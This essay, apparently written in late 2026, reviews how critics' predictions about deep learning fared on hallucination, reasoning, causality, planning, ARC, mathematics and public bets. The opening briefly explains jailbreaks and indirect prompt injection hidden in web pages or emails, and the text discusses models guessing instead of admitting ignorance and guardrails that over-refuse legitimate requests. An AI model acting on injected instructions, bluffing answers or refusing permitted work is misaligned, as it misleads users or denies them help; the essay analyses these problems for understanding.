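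A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read while doing a task for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Both are possible because the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as text. The model has learned to treat them differently, but usually no fixed barrier separates them.

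Marcus predicted that GPT-4's guardrails would "teeter" between too weak and too strong. This was reasonable to expect because harmful and harmless requests can look alike. If developers train a model to refuse more readily, it will turn away more poisoners, but also more nurses asking about overdoses. Better recognition of intent reduces both kinds of error, but at any given level of recognition, developers have to trade one against the other.

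In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus wrote that toxic language had become less common in ordinary use, though jailbreaks could still easily produce it. Google has since said that the success rate of indirect prompt injections against its Gemini 4 Carbon model has fallen to 0 percent, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. This is a real improvement on a fault that many people considered permanent. But even if a test finds no successes in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, and attackers who know the test can try other methods.

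### Why a language model guesses

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain these errors in two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, called pretraining, the network learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose somebody's birthday appears only once in that text, in an obituary. Nothing else in the text would let the network work out the date, but it has learned that a date belongs there. Kalai and colleagues proved that some errors then follow even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof turns a text generator into a judge, which accepts a statement as valid if the generator gives it more than a certain probability. When the judge is often wrong, the generator must be too:

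share of generated statements that are errors ≳ 2 × share of statements the judge misclassifies

For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true. The proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on the Transformer, the network design behind most language models.

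Developers could train the habit out in the second stage, but the usual way of grading encourages it. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right does better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is 60 percent sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering and should say "I don't know" instead.

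Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which may prefer an explanation that puts much of the blame on benchmarks. But other work supports that explanation. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes a training rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate score for declining that depends on the question's difficulty. If declining scores 0.3, guessing has a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 30 percent. However, *KARL* (2026) notes that methods that explicitly reward declining tend to make models refuse too often and become less accurate overall.

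Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that lack of information is only part of the problem. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten small open models both answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model wrote anything, they compared how strongly it favored its most likely opening for an answer with how strongly it favored its most likely opening for a refusal. This measure separated the two kinds of question well above chance, so the models had information about which ones were unanswerable. Yet on average they leaned toward answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11 to 41 percent.

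Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a median of about 5 percent of each network's components. Earlier components pushed toward an answer, and later ones counteracted this too weakly. Adding a small learned network that read these components raised the rate of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points. The added network had no built-in facts or rules.

### The same test, very different guessing rates

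Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions from six domains, including law, health and software engineering. When that version appeared in November 2025, the company found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The autumn 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

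Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had given rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's slightly older Gemini 4 Argon. For the last three, the published scores are enough to work out roughly what a user would see:

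| Model | Guessing rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 4% |

Argon's answers are the most trustworthy, but it answers only about half of the questions. Opus gets 17 more questions right than Argon and 15 more wrong. Which of the two is better depends on how harmful a mistake is.

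Rates from different tests can't be compared directly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch post for the same model gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2 percent, which the company changed to 2 percent within hours, as Fortune (2026) reported. A model can have a high rate on a set of hard questions, when the rate covers only the questions it failed, and a low rate on a different measure.

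### Does the spread count against architecture?

These four models' guessing rates run from 4 to 59 percent. Yet as far as anyone outside the companies knows, all four are large neural networks that learned first by predicting text and then from rewards. If a network's basic design made it hallucinate, models with similar designs should hallucinate at similar rates.

Comparisons within one company are more informative. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51 percent was down from 92 percent for OpenAI's previous leading model, while its accuracy rose only modestly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the Kalai paper, compares two smaller models on another set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined 1 percent, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. Since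 accuracy was about the same, the drop in errors came from guessing much less often.

This is strong evidence against architecture alone determining the rate. It is weaker evidence about whether architecture contributes at all, since none of the rates is zero. The companies also disclose little about their designs, so Argon might contain something that the others lack. Marcus complained about this secrecy when GPT-4 came out, but it also weakens his predictions, because they rested on a rumor about GPT-4's design.

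Some researchers think some hallucination is unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee a baseline amount, which bad incentives then raise. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match every computable truth on every input. But the proof treats the model only as a computable function, so it seems to apply equally to a program full of explicit rules, and it gives no reason to prefer built-in structure.

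Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers what it covers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless. Structure-first critics might favor this program because it consists entirely of explicit knowledge and rules, but it avoids hallucination by declining to answer, which networks can evidently learn to do as well.

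The critics' best reply is that a lower error rate isn't the same as reliability. Marcus called GPT-4 "only quantitatively better" than its predecessors, and in 2024 he wrote that scaling had helped without solving any of the problems he had listed. For some purposes he is right. A pharmacist could not act on unchecked answers if one in 14 were wrong, as with Carbon on these questions, or even one in 25. The questions are deliberately hard, so everyday errors should be rarer, but users often can't tell whether they have asked a hard question. The reply is weaker as an argument about architecture. If training can reduce guessing from 92 to 51 percent, or hold it at 4 percent, then anyone who claims that the remaining guessing is built into the design needs more evidence than its persistence.

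### Erratic behavior and upgrades that go backward

Marcus's first prediction, that GPT-4 would make foolish errors that were hard to anticipate, was safe, and it came true. Marcus noted in his review that the limitations section of OpenAI's report read much like his earlier criticisms. In early 2025, the free version of ChatGPT was still leaving states out of a table he asked for.

The most capable models of late 2026 make fewer such errors but can still be erratic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and adds, "We thought those days were behind us." This is one experienced user's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

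Such reversals bear on Marcus's concern about engineering. He cited the researcher Léon Bottou's comparison of machine learning with aircraft engines, which engineers build from simpler systems whose performance they can guarantee. Nobody can guarantee much about a new language model, even when it is better overall. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index but 3 points lower on its index for coding agents. The coding score fell mainly because the model dropped 14 points on a test of answering questions about code, where it left out key facts more often. A business with a product built on the old version would have had to run its own tests to find this out.

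### Connecting a model to other programs

Marcus's fourth prediction, bolder than the other two, was that nobody would be able to "simply and directly hook up" GPT-4 to a database or virtual assistant with predictable results. In June 2023, three months after releasing the model, OpenAI gave developers a standard way to do something very similar, now usually called tool calling.

A developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that looks up a customer's order, and describes the information each function needs. To use one, the model writes the function's name and that information in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the function and sends the result back as text. Developers can enforce the format with a filter that stops the model from writing anything that would break it. The receiving program can then read the request, but the request may still name the wrong customer.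 The filter is a set of explicit rules, so a critic can fairly say that the network did not achieve this reliability alone.

Today's AI agents rely on tool calling to search, edit files and operate business software, including in very large coding projects. A reader who took Marcus's prediction to mean that language models would only produce text for people to read would have been badly misled.

Learned systems still don't produce predictable results. AutomationBench-AA tests agents in simulated business software and scores the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking any of the rules it was given. In early September 2026, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 69. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon had reached 78 by the end of the month. These workflows are difficult, and agents do better on simple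 ones, but even the best of the three missed more than a fifth of the objectives. Marcus also predicted that builders of virtual assistants would be unable to translate users' words into their intentions reliably enough. Mowshowitz complained of this same problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, a model several generations later.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data (2018) | Partly held | Pretraining still does, but trained models can learn from a definition or a few trials |
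| Learns shallowly and transfers little (2018) | Failed | Near-perfect scores in unfamiliar environments |
| Presumes a stable world (2018) | Partly held | Knowledge in the weights still goes stale; search supplies much of what is missing |
| Answers often cannot be fully trusted (2018) | Held | Wrong answers remain common enough on hard questions to require checking, though far less so in some models |
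| Difficult to engineer with (2018) | Held | Products are everywhere, but developers still cannot guarantee that an upgrade will preserve what worked |
| GPT-4 will make erratic errors (prediction 1) | Held | It did, as nearly everyone expected |
| GPT-4 will hallucinate, with guardrails too weak or too strong (prediction 3) | Held | False answers and jailbreaks both stayed easy to produce |
| GPT-4's output will not reliably feed other programs (prediction 4) | Partly held | Developers connected it within months, but could not count on it to do what users meant |

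## Did learned systems learn to reason?

Four of Marcus's 2018 concerns are about reasoning: hierarchical structure, open-ended inference, prior knowledge and causation. So is his second prediction for GPT-4. Other critics made more specific claims, and some designed the tests that later counted against those claims. People on both sides often confuse "cannot reason" with "reasons unevenly". One clear case of reasoning would refute the first, which is an impossibility claim, but the second is a persistence claim and can be true of a system that also does brilliant work.

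### New uses for known words

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from everyday observation that anyone who understands one sentence also understands its close relatives. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this idea into a test called SCAN, in which a network has to translate commands into actions. The test's language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands.

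Take the command "jump opposite left after walk around left". The word "after" means that the second half comes first. To "walk around left" is to turn left and take a step, four times over. To "jump opposite left" is to turn left twice and then jump. The correct output is therefore:

LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

When the networks trained on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best of them got 99.8 percent of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained them on "jump" only as a command on its own, but on every use of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2 percent of the new "jump" commands right. When they did the same with "turn left", the best score was about 90 percent, because the action of turning left also occurs in commands like "walk left". But one network in that experiment could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" and not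 "jump right and turn left", the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said real minds don't have.

The networks also did badly when the test required longer action sequences than any in training, with a best score of 20.8 percent. The test was harder than it seems. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80 percent of the test commands contain a pattern like "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions by itself and so could not appear in training, where the limit was 22.

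Lake and Baroni suggested several remedies, including building more structure into the networks and letting an ordinary network practice on many tasks with similar rules. They tried the second in Lake and Baroni (2023), *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, which trains a network on a long series of small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network sees a few example commands with their outputs and must produce the output for a new combination. The meanings of the words change from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing them doesn't help. The network must instead learn how to pick up a word from an example and use it in a new place, which is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

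On the "jump" test, a standard Transformer with ordinary training got 99.27 percent of the commands wrong. With meta-learning, the error rate was 0.22 percent. Lake and Baroni also compared a meta-trained network with 25 people on an invented language, in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. People gave the systematic answer 80.7 percent of the time and the network 82.4 percent. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people.

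Even with meta-learning, the network still got every command in SCAN's length test wrong and could not handle forms of generalization that it had never practiced. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a way of prompting a model to break a problem into easier ones and solve them in order, and an OpenAI language model prompted this way got at least 99 percent of SCAN right, including the long commands. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "look around right thrice and walk twice", for which the model works up from "look right" to "look around right" and then to "look around right thrice". A critic can fairly object that people wrote the examples showing the model how to split commands.

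Fodor and Pylyshyn could still claim some support from these results. They said that this kind of network design doesn't guarantee systematicity, and the same design did produce one system that failed almost every "jump" command and another that passed almost all of them. But a system evidently doesn't need built-in rules to become systematic. Lake now accepts much of this. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks undermine the old case for a symbolic mind. They add that these networks learn from language and computer code, which are themselves symbolic systems.

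### Languages that no child could learn

When Chomsky and colleagues claimed in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, the only experiment they could cite used an older type of network.

*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by inventing impossible versions of English and training small GPT-2-style models on each. In one version, every sentence runs backward. In another, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural comes four words after the verb, and linguists generally think no human grammar counts words this way. Other versions shuffle the words at random or by a fixed scheme for each sentence length.

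The researchers measured learning by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(next piece of text))

A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. The models learned real English more efficiently than the impossible versions, and Kallini and colleagues concluded that the result challenged Chomsky's claim.

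Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, replied that the models had learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. The hardest one was random, so it had no order to learn. The next hardest used a different scheme for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many languages at once. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) notes that the experiment also left open whether models, like people, prefer rules about phrases to rules about counting.

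Experiments in more languages gave conflicting results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained small models on 12 languages, and in all but Italian the real language was easier to learn than every impossible version of it. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used nine languages and found that the impossible version was usually just as easy, and sometimes easier. The way each team made its impossible versions probably explains part of the difference. Yang and colleagues mostly shuffled words, while Ziv and colleagues also used milder changes, such as swapping the first and third words.

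Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with larger models. The table gives the increase in perplexity over the matching version of ordinary English:

| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the words after a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Put the verb's marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
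| Shuffle by a fixed scheme for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Shuffle at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the narrowing gaps to model size, and say that their results fit Chomsky's view better than the earlier experiments did. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a gap of 2.2 percent on the late verb marker, while a Llama model twice as large had 14.5 percent. The Llama and Qwen models had also been trained on enormous amounts of normal text before they saw any impossible English, so they were adapting what they had already learned, which a child learning a first language cannot do.

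Chomsky's claim is thus roughly right for some impossible languages and wrong for others. Even if it were right for all of them, it would not show that the models are bad at possible languages. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reject the idea that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings. They compare it to concluding that people, who learn language from sound, can represent only patterns of sound. Forming a question, for example, depends on sentence structure. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb from the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Early networks learned the wrong rule from data of this kind, but a different training objective led networks to the right rule from the same data. Futrell and Mahowald also mention an experiment in which people learned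 an "impossible" Italian about as well as real Italian.

The amount of data children need to learn language is better evidence for nativism. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a child is exposed to 10 to 100 million words, compared with trillions for a large model, and note that models trained on as few words as a child gets are much less impressive. This suggests that children start with something the models lack, but not that a model trained on more data must lack grammar.

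### Cause and effect

Pearl's argument that data about what happened cannot reveal what would happen if someone intervened is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that 100 patients are severely ill and 100 are mildly ill, and that the severely ill are more likely to take a certain drug:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) | 8 of 20 recovered (40%) |
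| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
| Everyone | 58 of 100 recovered (58%) | 72 of 100 recovered (72%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet people who took it did worse overall, because they were sicker to begin with. To find out what would happen if everyone took it, we weight each group's recovery rate by that group's share of all patients. With z standing for how ill the patient is:

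P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, z) × P(z) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70

Without the drug, the same calculation gives 0.60. But nothing in the 200 records justifies this adjustment. We have to know already that severity influenced who took the drug and that the drug did not cause the severity. Pearl calls this knowledge a causal model.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the argument to nearly all current language models, calling them "provably restricted to Level 1", the level of association. The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to systems that learn from observation alone. Language models also learn from text about causes, as Pearl acknowledged in 2023, and reinforcement learning lets them act and see the results. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places even simple programs that learn by trial and error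 on Pearl's second level, intervention.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that any agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. On this result, Pearl was right that robust systems need such a model, but the case for building structure in is partly undercut because systems can learn the model.

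The test results are harder to interpret. At the level of association, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) notes that modern models often get nearly all the simple questions right. The CLadder benchmark covers all three levels with about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4 answered 62 percent of them correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. But *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that because the questions supply the causal structure and all the numbers, they don't test whether a model can tell when the evidence justifies a causal conclusion.

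Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, tested whether models answer CLadder questions correctly by reasoning or by recalling facts such as that smoking causes cancer. They replaced words like "smoking" and "cancer" with labels like X1 and X2, which leaves the logic unchanged. Averaged over five small models, accuracy fell from 61.8 to 54.2 percent on questions about interventions and from 56.0 to 53.4 percent on counterfactual questions. Nine larger models lost an average of 6.7 points on interventions, so size didn't help much.

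Yu and Zhou conclude that these models show little evidence of causal reasoning without familiar words, which fits the results for interventions. The lack of any drop on association questions is less reassuring than they suggest, because the small models started at 50.8 percent and had almost no room to fall. Yu and Zhou also scored the models on the first word of the answer, which gave them no chance to work anything out. A person would find the drug calculation above hard under the same conditions. The study included no leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The experiment is good evidence that quick causal answers depend on familiar associations, but weak evidence about what the best models can do when they have time to reason.

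### Plans and puzzles

Kambhampati's 2024 claim that language models cannot plan by themselves rests partly on problems about stacks of blocks. The model has to turn one arrangement into another by listing moves of one block at a time. In a disguised version, the researchers replace the action names with unrelated words, so the logic is the same but the wording is unfamiliar.

Later that year, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that GPT-4 solved about 35 percent of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5 percent of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. It could not have solved half of the disguised problems by only reciting familiar plans, but the 45-point drop after a change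 of vocabulary shows that it did not work purely by logic either. On larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, it solved about 24 percent. A conventional planning program solved all of the standard problems, usually in a fraction of a second.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, which lowered most models' scores. Adding irrelevant remarks cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

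In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Marcus asked in a headline whether this was a knockout blow for language models.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test's design caused some of the models' failures. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and the models had to write out every move within a limited amount of text. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would produce the moves, the models could write one. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted these as failures.

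Both objections are right, but they don't explain all the failures. One model could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river puzzle that takes only 11. Small error rates also compound over long puzzles. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time will complete a ten-disk tower, which takes 1,023 moves, only about 36 percent of the time (0.999^1023 ≈ 0.36). Few people would make that many moves without a mistake either, and we would not usually say that they cannot reason.

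Current models plan much better than these. GPT-6 Astra had to plan its moves to get a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, though agents are still less dependable with business software.

### Chollet's moving test

ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of a test that Chollet introduced in 2019. In the original, each task shows a few pairs of small colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every task has a new rule, so memorized answers are of little use. Chollet wrote at the time that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach it.

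Chollet was right about the techniques of 2019, and progress on his ARC-AGI test was slow for five years. GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's cost limit and 87.5 percent with far more computing. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He also predicted that o3 might score below 30 percent on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computing. When that test appeared in 2025, the released version of o3 scored about 3 percent. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

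Chollet has been more willing than most critics to say what would change his mind. He said that artificial general intelligence would be here when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is a fair standard for general intelligence but a strange one for reasoning, since a system could reason very well and still have a weakness that somebody could build a test around. Particular weaknesses also disappear quickly. The first version of his benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, lasted about five years, and the next two together lasted less than two years.

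### Research mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest test of the claim that learned systems cannot reason, because a proof of an open problem cannot be in the training data. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and its problems are research-level. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved.

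Then AI began to settle famous open questions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems in a very large class. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

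The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. It dates from 1859 and gives the best possible bounds on how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it and a more general version with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that volunteers confirmed the result the next day with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters on the site Metaculus had been predicting a solution around 2035, and as recently as July had predicted one in the 2040s.

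In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. An exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought that current AI could not have succeeded without that guidance. The proof also depended on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, so it is an open question whether it counts as a success for learning alone. Marcus compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but didn't generalize to much else.

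Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, supports Marcus's point about the guidance. Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. But he also writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and credits Claude with a crucial step that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a reason to be generous. Still, if Claude did supply a crucial step in the proof, it was reasoning, even though Alpöge chose the direction.

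Expert guidance also can't explain the other results. Torres relays a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue was built for chess, while Claude is a general-purpose language model that people also use to write software and answer letters.

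In mathematics, a program can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds, and its developers can reward it for success. Marcus's better point is that this probably won't carry over to fields like medicine, where no such program exists.

### Diagnosis

Medicine also came up in Marcus's second prediction for GPT-4. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, its AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease, rather than being given all the facts at the start as they would be in an exam.

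Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians with access to reference materials were right on 36 percent. Generalists would normally refer such patients to a specialist, so the more typical emergency cases are a fairer comparison. On those, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

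Choosing the next test is the kind of open-ended inference that Marcus thought deep learning would struggle with. A simulated patient is easier to deal with than a real one, who may be confused or leave something out, and a system that is wrong in one case in five still needs a doctor to check it. But the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can reason only where proofs can be checked automatically.

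It does not refute the prediction, which was about GPT-4. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary block problems and did only moderately better than chance on causal questions, so a reader who expected in December 2022 that it would reason unreliably would have been right.

### Can't reason, or reasons unevenly?

As of late 2026, "learned systems cannot reason" is no longer tenable as a claim about what they can do. A critic can still defend it by saying that the models only imitate reasoning, or that their reasoning isn't genuine. But unless the critic names something that an imitation could not do, this is a claim about the definition of "reasoning", and no proof or diagnosis that a model produces could count against it.

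The claim that learned systems reason unevenly has held up much better. One model solved nearly every block problem until the words changed, and another managed 31 moves of one puzzle but not 11 of a different one. People reason unevenly too. Griffiths and colleagues note that both humans and language models judge an argument's logic less accurately when the argument conflicts with what they know about the world. But we have long experience of where people go wrong, and much less of where a new model will. Marcus's point about checking may help predict where a new model will fail, since developers can train a model most intensively on tasks where a program can grade the answers.

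### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No natural way to deal with hierarchical structure (Marcus, 2018) | Failed | Standard networks learned to compose commands after suitable practice, and larger ones handle grammar fluently |
| Struggles with open-ended inference (Marcus, 2018) | Partly held | AI beat generalist physicians at working up a diagnosis, but strong models still misjudge what users want |
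| Poorly integrated with prior knowledge (Marcus, 2018) | Failed | The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years |
| Cannot tell causation from correlation (Marcus, 2018) or reason about interventions (Pearl, 2018) | Partly held | Observation alone is still not enough, but text and action supply what is missing; quick answers lean on familiar words |
| Learns impossible languages as easily as real ones (Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) | Partly held | Nearly true of reversed sentences, false of heavily shuffled ones |
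| Language models cannot plan by themselves (Kambhampati, 2024) | Partly held | True of GPT-4; later models plan well, though not dependably |
| Models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning (Apple researchers, 2024) | Undecided | Nobody has specified what "genuine" would require |
| Existing techniques cannot approach ARC (Chollet, 2019) | Held | Scores stayed low until a new kind of training arrived in 2024 |
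| ARC-AGI-2 may hold o3 below 30 percent (Chollet, 2024) | Held | The released model scored about 3 percent |
| GPT-4's reasoning and medical advice will be unreliable (prediction 2) | Held | It failed most planning problems and did only moderately better than chance on causal ones |

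## How have the critics' public bets fared?

Several of the verdicts so far depended on what a critic meant by a word like "reliably". A bet should avoid this problem because both sides agree on the terms and a deadline in advance. But nobody accepted Marcus's largest offers, and his most detailed bet runs until the end of 2027. A bet about AI-generated pictures ended in 2025, though the two sides still disagree about what it proved.

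### The offers to Elon Musk

In May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus (2022), in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that AI in 2029 would not be able to:

- watch a movie and explain what is going on, including the characters' motives;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
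- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking with a non-expert;
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check.

Marcus had adapted the list from one he wrote with Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) announced that the author Vivek Wadhwa had matched the stake and other experts had raised the pool to $500,000. Musk did not reply.

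Even without a bet, the five claims are still predictions with dates. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to manage all three. The change was late but fair, because the original letter defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general".

Forecasters on Metaculus expected Marcus to be wrong. In early January 2025, they gave a 96 percent chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030, and by July they gave 97 percent. But the question's title doesn't say that a single system must accomplish them, so the question may be easier to satisfy than Marcus's terms.

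Marcus's next offer was much safer. When Musk forecast in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. Damion Hankejh then raised the stake to $10 million, the sum in the title of Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus's *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* explained that to win, he and Hankejh would have needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. They would have won, but Musk ignored this offer too. Marcus says he got no answer to another million-dollar offer in 2026.

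### Ten tasks, eight needed

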